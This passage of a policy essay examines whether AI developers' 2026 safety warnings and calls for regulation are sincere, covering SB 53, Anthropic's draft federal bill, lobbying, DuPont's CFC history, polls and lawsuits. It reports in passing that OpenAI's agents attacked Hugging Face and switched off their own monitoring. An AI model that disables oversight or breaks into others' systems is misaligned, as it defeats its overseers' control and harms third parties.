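SB 53 has led developers to publish documents more reliably than it has changed their behaviour. In its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI promised to assign each new model one of three risk tiers in each of four areas: cyberattacks; chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; manipulation; and loss of control. According to *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026), the company then released GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra without assigning any tiers. It did assess both models under its older Preparedness Framework, but that framework has no category for loss of control.

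The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, alleges at least three violations by OpenAI this year. Its first accusation, in February, concerned a coding model called GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI replied that the wording of its own framework had been ambiguous (Fortune, 2026). It says it is confident that it complies with the law. If the Midas Project is right on all three counts, the fines would total at most $3 million, less than the invented company loses from one day's delay.

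The law also missed the year's most important incident, the attack on Hugging Face, which California said did not meet the threshold for a report, as Pho describes. SB 53 counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. It also counts cases where a model deceives its developer to escape controls, but only if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour. From 2027 the state will publish the incidents it learns about, but only in anonymous, aggregated form, according to the law firm McGuireWoods (2025), so customers and recruits won't be able to use the figures to compare companies.

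A month after the attack became public, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. It wanted the law to cover models still in training or testing, and it was the first major developer to ask for changes, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. This is the clearest case of a rival changing its position on a law. But the duty OpenAI proposed applied only to conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information, so the thousands of posts by OpenAI's agents on a German wiki would probably not have counted.

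California can use other laws against a careless developer. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation of the attack in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He told an audience that month that his staff were also watching Anthropic closely (Cheng, *Rob Bonta*, 2026).

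On 16 November he sued OpenAI for creating a public nuisance and deceiving the public about safety. He wants a court to change how the company works and take away any profits from the risky practices, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). That could cost far more than $1 million. The California Department of Justice's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) argues that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's experiments. The state is trying to make the company bear more of L in the inequality.

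OpenAI objects that Bonta's suit singles it out for a problem every major developer has found. The objection has some merit, because the complaint relies partly on OpenAI's own reports that its agents had switched off monitoring, and a rival could conclude that publishing nothing is safer. A law requiring every developer to report such incidents would remove the advantage of staying silent.

### What developers ask for now

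In June 2026, Amodei argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that transparency laws were no longer enough. Anthropic had supported them in California, New York and Illinois because, he wrote, nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 what form the risks would take, and detailed rules might have missed the real ones. He now wants rules like those for aircraft. An outside examiner would test every model above a certain size for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed, with safeguards against political favouritism. Companies would also have to secure their models and report incidents promptly.

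The bill that Anthropic then took to Congress was much more cautious. Politico published a leaked draft on 16 October. It would have let the government act only against a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Only the Commerce Department could have suspended a model, and only by persuading a federal court. The draft would also have overridden state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, including SB 53.

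Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, defended the draft bill, saying it translated the company's published ideas but left out some of what the company wanted. He conceded that the wording on state law was "not precise enough". In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) replies that a company circulates a bill to show what it is asking for, so a weak draft becomes the starting point for negotiation.

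Six weeks after the leak, Amodei published five principles for a federal law:

1. Developers must assess the risks of their models.
2. Outsiders must test the models and audit the companies.
3. Every frontier developer must host embedded evaluators.
4. A speed limit must prevent full recursive self-improvement.
5. The law must provide for pacing the frontier as a whole.

He now wants federal law to be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling", with states free to go further in most areas. Mowshowitz quotes him as adding that a company that obeys the new law should still be liable for harm it causes by failing to take reasonable care. This matters for the inequality because a law that gave companies immunity in exchange for compliance would add to P but reduce L. Mowshowitz agrees with him on both points, but Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, describes a "chilly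 reception" outside Anthropic.

Anthropic is trying to repeat the history of safety frameworks with the third principle, since it began hosting evaluators before asking for a law. The fourth and fifth principles have no such history. Anthropic plans to try waiting 14 days before using a new model for research, which could show whether a modest speed limit is workable.

OpenAI has moved in the same direction. In September, Altman called for federal regulation and government help in negotiating a slowdown treaty with China. Google has focused more on limiting the number of rules. In March 2025, it asked the White House to support a federal law that would override state laws on frontier models. When it signed the European code that July, it warned that the AI Act could slow development in Europe. Meta has resisted most openly, refusing to sign the code and spending heavily on state elections.

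### Campaign money and the November elections

The companies and people opposed to strict rules started with much more money. Leading the Future, a campaign group backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, raised about $125 million in 2025. Meta had put $65 million into its own groups by February 2026. Together, these early sums were more than nine times the $20 million that Anthropic gave that month to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

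Leading the Future chose Alex Bores, who had sponsored the RAISE Act, as its first target when he ran for Congress. Other state legislators could see that sponsoring a safety bill might make them targets too. Donations by Brockman, OpenAI's president, also make the company's requests for regulation harder to interpret, because he was funding campaigns against the kind of state law that OpenAI later asked California to strengthen.

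Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January 2027. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, judged that the industry's campaign groups had done poorly and those favouring safety had done well. But it doubted that AI had decided many votes outside some local contests, so the result is weak evidence of what Anthropic's $20 million achieved.

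Transformer also wrote that strong AI legislation had become much more likely, although President Trump would still have to sign it. ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) reports that he has called talk of AI's risks to humanity a "HOAX". If he vetoed the legislation, supporters would need two-thirds of both houses to override him.

### When a weak law blocks a stronger one

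Anthropic's draft competed with a stronger bill. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft that would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that, in exchange, the draft required audits of the leading developers twice a year. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that one safety group complained it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Obernolte and Trahan introduced a version in July as the FRONTIER Act. By October, safety advocates were presenting it as the better alternative to Anthropic's bill.

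Hashim (2026) argues against Anthropic's version in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*. Evaluators could certify themselves, with no licence and no official standards, so they might compete to offer the cheapest and least demanding audit. A court deciding whether to block a model would have to consider how blocking it would harm the developer and its users, but would not have to consider the harm of leaving it available. The Commerce Department could never raise the standard and the states would lose their power to do so, which would leave only Congress to strengthen the rules, and Hashim expects it to be slow. He does think the draft has better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on security and on automated AI research.

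A weak law can still be worth having if the alternative is nothing. Let a strong federal law count as 1, the existing state laws as s, and the weak federal law that replaces them as w. If q is the chance that Congress would otherwise pass the strong law, the weak law is the better choice only when

w > q + (1 − q) × s

Suppose the state laws achieve 20% of what a strong law would and the weak law achieves 40%. The weak law is then worth accepting if the strong one has less than a 25% chance of passing. An advocate could reasonably have accepted such a bargain in early 2026 and rejected it after the November elections, without changing her mind about either bill. Hashim's criticism is more serious, because he argues that the draft might make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is today. If he is right, the weak law is worse than the state laws in that respect, and the bargain is bad whatever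 Congress does next.

The formula assumes that the weak law completely prevents the strong one. If states could add their own rules, as Amodei now proposes, a weak federal law would do much less damage. It could still reduce the pressure on Congress to revisit the subject.

### DuPont and the ozone layer

The American company DuPont made about a quarter of the world's chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which cooled refrigerators and propelled aerosol sprays. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would destroy the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. DuPont promised to stop making CFCs if reputable evidence showed a danger to health, but then opposed most regulation for over a decade.

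DuPont also began looking for CFC substitutes in the 1970s, but it largely stopped around 1981, when the Reagan administration seemed unlikely to regulate. The substitutes would have cost several times as much as CFCs, so few customers would buy them unless a law took CFCs off the market, and DuPont had funded the research because it expected such a law.

In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. The US government was under pressure to act alone. In September 1986 DuPont backed international limits on CFCs and restarted its research. A year later governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which was to halve the use of CFCs by the end of the century. On 4 March 1988 DuPont refused a request from three senators to stop making CFCs altogether. Twenty days later it promised to stop, after a scientific panel led by NASA had found that the ozone layer was thinning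 over the northern hemisphere too.

DuPont had a good deal to gain from regulation. CFCs made up only about 2% of its sales and had become a cheap commodity, while the substitutes would be more expensive and harder for small producers to make. A treaty, unlike an American law, would also bind its European competitors. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) argues that DuPont came to see regulation as a source of profit. But most of these advantages already existed when DuPont turned the senators down, so the new evidence probably mattered too.

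DuPont's self-interest helped to end the use of CFCs. Once the largest producer was promising substitutes, other companies could no longer say that a phase-out was impossible, and by 1992 governments had agreed to end production in rich countries by 1996. But DuPont also wanted to sell the substitutes for long enough to recover its investment. Some of them, the HCFCs, still damaged the ozone layer, though much less than CFCs did. Others, the HFCs, were powerful greenhouse gases, and governments did not agree to cut those until 2016.

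An AI developer that has already paid for strong safeguards and outside evaluators has a similar interest in a law that requires them, whether or not it also hopes to burden its rivals. It has much less commercial interest in a law that slows AI development. DuPont could sell its customers another refrigerant, but a developer that holds back its next model can only keep selling the old one.

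## How officials and the public hear a developer's warning

A developer that asks for a law needs officials and voters to take its warning seriously. They have reason to doubt it, because the company sells the product it is warning about and the law would also bind its competitors.

### What warnings do to listeners

A few alarming headlines can change people's opinions slightly. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. One group read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity's survival, each with a short opening text. Other groups read about AI's present harms, such as bias and misinformation, or its benefits, and a control group read nothing.

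The headlines about extinction raised people's rating of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. Hoes and Gilardi mainly tested whether such headlines distract people from present harms, and found no consistent sign of it. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That result narrowly missed statistical significance after a correction for the number of tests, and it did not recur in the larger third experiment. In the third experiment, people in every group thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than a catastrophe.

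A long discussion seems to change minds much more than headlines do. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports a survey at Harvard University (2026), where an audience heard a talk on AI risk followed by a two-sided conversation. The median estimate of the risk to humanity's survival, if developers built advanced AI unimpeded, rose from 50% to 70%. People who knew less about AI risk beforehand tended to change their estimates more. But the audience had chosen to attend, and there was no comparison group that heard a different talk, so the size of the change is weak evidence of how the general public would respond.

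People can also believe a warning and do nothing about it. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, asked 1,063 Americans which messages would make them most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative. Each person answered 15 questions, each time choosing the most and least compelling of four messages from a set of 18. Messages about jobs did best, those about children also did well, and those about human extinction came last overall.

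Trippenbach and his colleagues want to mobilise the public and conclude that campaigners should talk about everyday harms. Their method ranks messages against each other, so it can't show whether the weakest message has no effect or just a smaller effect than the others. They also ran the test in October 2025, nine months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

### Whether the speaker matters

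None of these experiments had different speakers give the same warning. The closest are two focus-group tests by the research firm Engagious, described in *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026). In a dial test, participants turn a dial as they listen to show how they feel about what they hear.

The first script argued that people should worry about catastrophes because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned of them. Liberals found this fairly convincing but conservatives did not. For the second round, in August 2026, Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with a simple account of the attack on Hugging Face. Most participants had never heard of the attack, and many were horrified. Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect" and says people stopped dismissing warnings of future dangers as fearmongering.

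Engagious published no sample size or effect size. The second script also differed in other ways, such as that it included an admission that the danger sounded like science fiction, so the incident may not account for all of the script's effect. But if the result holds, a developer whose main audience is a Republican administration has a problem, because its chief executive's opinion carries least weight with that audience. The developer would do better to describe what happened at Hugging Face, or to let someone else describe it.

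Changing who delivers a message doesn't always change how people respond to it. In an online experiment about AI's effects on the environment, it hardly mattered whether a message came from a scientist or a journalist. But neither had an obvious stake in the issue, whereas a developer does.

Having a stake in an issue can make speakers more persuasive when they argue against their own interest. In 1966 Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams had students read a newspaper interview with a convicted criminal. He persuaded almost nobody when he argued for more lenient courts, but when he argued for stricter courts he was about as persuasive as a respected public official who made the same case. Readers assumed he meant it because he had nothing to gain from stricter courts.

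By the same logic, a company that asks for limits on its own business should be unusually convincing, but only if listeners think the limits would hurt it. People can disagree about whether regulation would hurt a developer, whereas everyone can see that a criminal benefits from lenient courts. Each suspicious interpretation of developers' warnings suggests some hidden way the developer benefits from giving them.

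Former employees are in a better position to persuade people than the companies they left. Daniel Kokotajlo risked about $2 million of equity when he left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, and Jacob Coxon probably gave up millions when he left Anthropic. An experiment could measure how much more persuasive former employees are by attributing the same text at random to a chief executive, an academic or someone who had just resigned.

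### Polls on AI companies and rules

Most Americans already favour slower development and government control, so developers are not asking for something unpopular.

| Poll, 2026 | Result |
|---|---|
| Reuters/Ipsos, September | 73% worry that AI companies have not done enough to prevent serious harm |
| Reuters/Ipsos, September | 55% say that slowing AI development would be good, 13% that it would be bad |
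| Reuters/Ipsos, September | 73% put safe development ahead of the US lead in AI, 23% the reverse |
| AP-NORC, October | 64% say AI is developing too fast, 27% that the pace is about right, 8% that it is too slow |
| AP-NORC, October | About 80% say it is extremely or very important that the government keeps AI under human control |

The Reuters/Ipsos figures come from *Americans Are Growing More Worried About AI* (International Business Times, 2026), and the AP-NORC figures come from *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026). *Will AI harm humans?* (CBS News) describes a similar September poll in which most respondents worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, but wanted to slow development rather than stop it.

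The same public has little confidence in the companies. According to Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026*, the AI industry is now among the least trusted industries the firm tracks in the United States. The distrust is mostly confined to rich English-speaking countries, and trust is stable or rising in most others. Trippenbach and colleagues cite a 2025 survey of the United States and four European countries in which 42% of people thought AI developers did not have the public's interests and safety in mind, and 33% thought they did.

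Distrust of developers doesn't have to hurt their case for regulation. Someone who thinks the companies are reckless has a good reason to want a law, and in the script that Engagious tested, the case for rules was that companies were not taking safety seriously. A developer's warning can therefore help bring about P, the legal penalty in the inequality, without earning the developer any R. Participants in Engagious' first round supported six specific measures whether or not they feared a catastrophe. Conservatives preferred such measures to the idea of "more regulation."

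The polls are weaker evidence of what officials will do, because people can express a view on AI without letting it decide their vote. In the same 2025 survey, the public ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. Ortutay and Sanders report that 67% of Americans disapprove of how President Trump has handled AI, but that few think either party would handle it better, so neither has gained much from the issue. An Associated Press article carried by ABC News reports that Trump calls the danger a hoax and that his adviser David Sacks dismisses calls for a slowdown as the work of a "Doomer Industrial Complex".

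### Warnings as advertising

Some critics think the warnings are a sales pitch, because a model that sounds powerful enough to threaten humanity also sounds powerful enough to be useful to a business. The argument is strongest for warnings about abilities that customers would pay for. When Anthropic said that Mythos was too good at finding security flaws for general release, it was also telling security teams how capable the model was, and telling investors the same thing shortly before it sold them shares.

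The theory that warnings are advertising explains warnings about losing control of a model less well. A bank might pay extra for a model that can find weaknesses in its software, but it is unlikely to pay extra for one that might break into another company while doing so. Anthropic and OpenAI have both published detailed reports of such incidents, and a marketing department would have left out most of those details.

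Another weakness is that hype and fear can rise together without either causing the other. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) suggests a simpler explanation for the period after 2022, in which ChatGPT's success attracted investment and the rush to build more powerful systems then worried people. The polls also don't suggest that frightening the public improves the industry's image. The share of Americans who think AI is bad for society rose from 36% to 39% in a month, according to International Business Times. A company could still accept a worse public reputation if it impressed a few large customers.

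### Warnings as distraction

Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, argues that talk of extinction draws attention away from dangers that already exist. She told the Associated Press that armed forces already use AI systems to kill people. The article, carried by ABC News, lists other subjects that companies might prefer to avoid, including mass surveillance, the environmental effect of data centres and hacking by their own models.

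The experiments by Hoes and Gilardi suggest that ordinary readers can worry about one AI risk without worrying less about another. But legislative committees have limited time for hearings, and regulators have limited staff. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this distinction, noting that the experiments don't settle what happens to research funding, expertise and regulators' attention. If Congress spends the spring on loss of control, it may not get to military targeting until the autumn, however worried its members are about both.

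There is some evidence that legislatures can handle both distant dangers and present harms. In the autumn of 2025, California enacted SB 53 and a separate law on companion chatbots that includes protections for children. The charge that warnings about distant dangers distract from present harms is more convincing when a company uses those dangers to argue for supervising itself. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* rejects most of the charge but concedes that executives who resist regulation and promote self-regulation could well draw attention away from present harms.

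Shoker's examples also suggest that a developer can answer her criticism by supporting rules that address present harms and would cost it money, along with rules on future harms. Anthropic did something like this when it gave up its Pentagon contract over autonomous weapons and surveillance, so her criticism applies less to Anthropic than to a company that took the work.

### Regulatory capture and rivals' costs

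Regulatory capture happens when an industry or its leading firms shape rules for their own benefit. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation because it keeps out competitors. Sacks has accused Anthropic of using fear to achieve regulatory capture at the expense of startups. Hallas (2026) reports in *Big Tech is leading AI safety guardrail calls* that critics similarly worry the safety campaign would push aside American companies that favour open-source models.

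A large company can gain from a law that costs it money. Economists call this raising rivals' costs. Suppose a new law requires every AI developer, whatever its size, to spend $20 million a year on testing and paperwork.

| | Large developer | Small developer |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly revenue | $50 billion | $200 million |
| Cost of complying | $20 million | $20 million |
| Share of revenue | 0.04% | 10% |

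If the small developer was making a profit of $15 million a year, it now loses $5 million a year and may have to close. Suppose it closes and half of its customers move to the large developer, bringing $100 million in revenue. If the large developer keeps 30% of that as profit, it gains $30 million from a law that costs it $20 million. If ten such competitors closed, it would gain $300 million, and the law would still cost it $20 million.

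The calculation depends on the small developer having to pay. But it would escape most of SB 53's duties, because its revenue is below the law's $500 million threshold. The large developer would then pay $20 million and win no customers. It could still gain at the expense of a mid-sized rival with $600 million in revenue, since the same $20 million would be more than 3% of that.

Karpf makes a subtler version of the charge. He believes Amodei is sincere, but describes the plan for pacing as "a series of proposals that all benefit Anthropic" and expects the company to revise any that get in its way. Anthropic would like every competitor to adopt testing and auditing that it already has in place. Karpf would rather see regulators such as the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) hold companies liable for harm their products cause, which regulators can try without asking the industry to help write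 a new law.

Karpf's description fits some proposals better than others. A company that already hosts evaluators would gain if its rivals had to host them too. But Amodei has also asked for an outside examiner whose findings could lead the government to block a model's release, and the most capable models, including Anthropic's, are the most likely to fail a test for dangerous capabilities. Karpf's other prediction has better support, because Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause once the promise became a serious obstacle.

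### Protecting a lead

A leading company might also want a slowdown to keep its lead. The Associated Press article at ABC News suggests that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted to look like cautious market leaders when they needed new capital, and to influence the debate before the midterm elections. Karpf adds that Anthropic was telling investors about a possible $30 trillion market, and that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public".

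A slowdown can make a lead last longer. Suppose a rival would catch up with the leader in 18 months. If a law halves the speed of both companies, catching up takes 36 months. During that time, the leader keeps the customers who want the best model and spends less on research.

Other kinds of slowdown let rivals catch up with the leader. If a law forbids anyone to go beyond a certain level of capability until safeguards are ready, the leader reaches that level first and has to wait while the others arrive. Amodei's proposed limit on recursive self-improvement seems closer to this kind. So anyone who accuses a company of wanting to freeze the race in its favour needs to say which slowdown the company has asked for.

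The suspicion is strongest over cheap Chinese models. Many of these are open-weight, meaning anyone can download, run and modify them. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, points out that the big American developers are warning of danger just as such models erode their commercial advantage. Even a bill that isn't rigged can hurt these competitors, because a rule that a developer must monitor its users, or be able to withdraw a dangerous model, is impossible to meet once thousands of people have their own copies.

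Anthropic's behaviour in July 2026 added to the suspicion. Nvidia organised a letter defending open-weight models while the Trump administration was considering limits on them. The three leading developers, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, did not sign at first. OpenAI and Google signed within days, leaving Anthropic as the only one that had not. Anthropic said it opposed a ban. Mike Masnick, writing on the technology site Techdirt, replied that the company merely wanted to ban everything that makes open-weight models good.

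Global Times' *GT Economic Investigates* (2026) similarly argues that the American companies want to keep their dominance of the market. Its best evidence is that they kept expanding their computing power and releasing new models while calling for a slowdown. But Global Times is Chinese state media, and Chinese developers would lose most from American restrictions, so its interest in this conclusion is as clear as Anthropic's in the opposite one.

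A developer's motive for warning about a rival's model is very hard to infer, because the same model often threatens both the developer's business and public safety. When the Chinese model GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos at exploiting security flaws, Anthropic faced a cheaper competitor and the world had another powerful hacking tool. Users can also remove the safeguards from an open-weight model, and no developer can recall it. Anthropic would have reason to warn about such models whether it cared only about money or only about safety.

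### Alexander's reply

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who has written about AI risk for many years, thinks all these theories of a corporate plot are plainly false. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026), he argues that experts outside the companies are just as worried, that the companies' leaders were worried before they had companies, and that such a plot would be very foolish.

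For the first, he cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at major AI conferences, most of them academics. More than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, and 72% said AI safety research should have a higher priority. Two of the three scientists who shared the 2018 Turing Award for deep learning, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, now campaign about the danger. The third, Yann LeCun, who runs an AI company worth $3 billion, says he isn't worried.

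The survey is good evidence that the concern did not start as marketing, but weaker evidence of how large the danger is, because researchers who worry about AI may be more willing to respond and the answers depend on the question asked. An earlier survey that Hoes and Gilardi mention had a median estimate of 5%. Even 5% would be alarming for most technologies, so the difference hardly affects Alexander's point about motives.

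His second argument is based on dates. Amodei discussed the risk that superintelligence would destroy humanity in a recorded debate in October 2013, when he did not work in the technology industry. In 2017, while working at OpenAI, he said in an interview that he hoped organisations developing AI could learn to cooperate. That year he also hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, who presented executives with a plan for a coalition of AI developers to prevent an arms race. According to Hedley, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept asking how the company would raise more money and win.

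Amodei therefore did not invent his worry in 2026 to help sell shares. But the dates are weaker evidence about his motives for the policies he now supports. His 2017 remarks were about cooperation in general, and Anthropic's leaked draft bill, which would override state laws, came nine years later, when the company had a great deal to protect.

Alexander's third argument is plausible. A company that wanted protection from competitors could lobby quietly, as companies in other industries do, without telling customers and investors that its product might kill them. A company that issued such warnings would also have to expect opponents to quote them. But a company might still have tried this strategy, because companies often misjudge publicity, and a plan that looks bad in hindsight may have seemed clever at the time.

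Alexander's arguments are a strong reply to the claim that the leaders are lying about being afraid. But they don't answer Karpf, who agrees that Amodei believes what he says. A sincere person can still propose rules that benefit him without realizing it.

Experiments on bargaining show how easily this happens. In the 1990s Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and their colleagues gave pairs of students the file from a real lawsuit over a motorcycle accident and had them try to settle it, one as the plaintiff and the other as the defendant. When students learned their roles before reading the file, 28% of the pairs failed to agree, compared with 6% when they learned their roles afterwards. The students who knew their roles first had read the same evidence as the others but came away with different ideas of what was fair.

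A safety law can respond to a real danger and still favour a company that caused much of the alarm. In 2007 Mattel, the largest toymaker in the United States, recalled toys that had lead in their paint, which is dangerous to children. The next year Congress required independent laboratories to test children's products. Mattel then persuaded regulators to approve its own laboratories for the tests, while people who made wooden toys in small workshops had to pay an outside laboratory to test each product. Congress gave the smallest makers some relief in 2011.

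### Warnings that opponents use against the company

On 12 November 2026, nonprofits including Public Citizen sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced AI models. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that the suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and cites company leaders' own warnings that the technology could threaten humanity.

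American courts generally let plaintiffs use a company's own statements as evidence against it. A developer that has called its technology a possible threat to humanity can't easily argue that nobody could have foreseen the danger, though it can still argue that its models are safe enough or that the decision belongs to lawmakers. The nonprofits are asking for a great deal, and a judge may well refuse. But if they won, the order would stop all five competitors at once, which none of them can do alone.

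The chatbot subscribers who sued in September over an alleged agreement to slow down also relied on company leaders' public statements. Their suit did not name Meta, which has resisted regulation more openly than the others, but the nonprofits' suit does. Saying less therefore gives a company only partial protection.

The FTC's investigation is a less clear case. In October, the agency confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law, CBS News reports in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). It reportedly asked for documents about incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). The agency said people at other AI companies had received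 such demands too. Anthropic said the investigation could bring significant costs and change how it designs its models.

The FTC began this investigation in the summer, before Amodei and Altman called for a slowdown, so it seems to have been reacting more to the incidents than to the warnings. A company would be wrong to see the investigation as punishment for speaking out, although it might reasonably worry about disclosing its next incident.

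Anthropic's warnings have also lost it support among people who share its fears. On 18 November, the day before the company's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), the statement's central complaint is that Anthropic warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week. In 2023 the center had published a one-sentence warning about extinction, which Amodei and Altman both signed.

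The signatories of the new statement included safety researchers and accelerationists, who want AI development to go faster. Some would like Anthropic to act on its warnings and others would like it to stop giving them, but both groups can see the gap between what it says and what it builds. A rival with a similar gap might close it by becoming more careful or, more easily, by saying less.

A developer also takes a legal risk by staying silent about the dangers of its AI. For decades, American tobacco companies publicly denied or played down what their own researchers had told them about smoking. Their internal documents, once public, helped states win a 1998 settlement worth at least $206 billion over 25 years. A developer whose staff discuss catastrophic risks in private messages can expect plaintiffs to ask for those messages after an accident. It would then have to explain why its public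 statements differed from what it had told its employees.

The lawsuits and hostile statements that followed the warnings also bear on the theory that the warnings are a sales trick. A company that expected this response and gave a warning anyway is more likely to have been sincere. But Amodei and Altman may not have expected it. A warning given in 2027 will be better evidence of sincerity, because every developer has now seen what can follow.

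### Checking a proposal

A reader who can't tell whether a chief executive is sincere can ask what his company would have to change when the rule he wants took effect. Anthropic's leaked draft bill would have required little change from the company, because the government could have acted only against an imminent disaster. A limit on recursive self-improvement would restrict Anthropic much more, if Mowshowitz is right that its prospects depend on automating AI research. Mandatory embedded evaluators fall in between. They would now burden Anthropic's rivals more than Anthropic, but Anthropic accepted that burden first, when no law required it.

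The best way to check whether a rule is meant to raise rivals' costs is to look at how it treats small companies. SB 53 does well by this test because it has a revenue threshold. A rule that no open-weight developer could satisfy does badly, even if it exempts startups on paper, and its sponsor should have to explain why a narrower rule would not work. However, an exemption is evidence only about motives. Small companies can build dangerous models, so a rule that exempts all of them may be fair to competitors and still leave the public at risk.

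Officials and the public also have reason to ask who would check that the developer obeys, who pays those evaluators and who can dismiss them. Karpf doubts that embedded evaluators can stay independent at a company that advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. If they earn a fifth of that, he expects them to apply for jobs at the company they are examining. If the company's funders pay them well, they depend on those funders. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed in 2001. Most of these concerns would be addressed by a levy on all frontier developers, paid to a public body that chose the evaluators and barred them from joining the company for some years afterwards. A developer that supported such a levy would be easier to believe than one that wanted to choose its own evaluator.

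Officials and the public can also judge a proposal by its date. Amodei's interest in cooperation among AI developers goes back to at least 2017, long before he had a lead to protect. He called for a slowdown in 2026, when Anthropic was winning, which is a reason to look harder at that call. But the evidence of danger had also changed by then, and a company that never revised its proposals would be ignoring what it learned. A new proposal is easier to accept when it follows a new incident, as the proposal for embedded evaluators followed the attack on Hugging Face, than when it follows a competitor's price cut.
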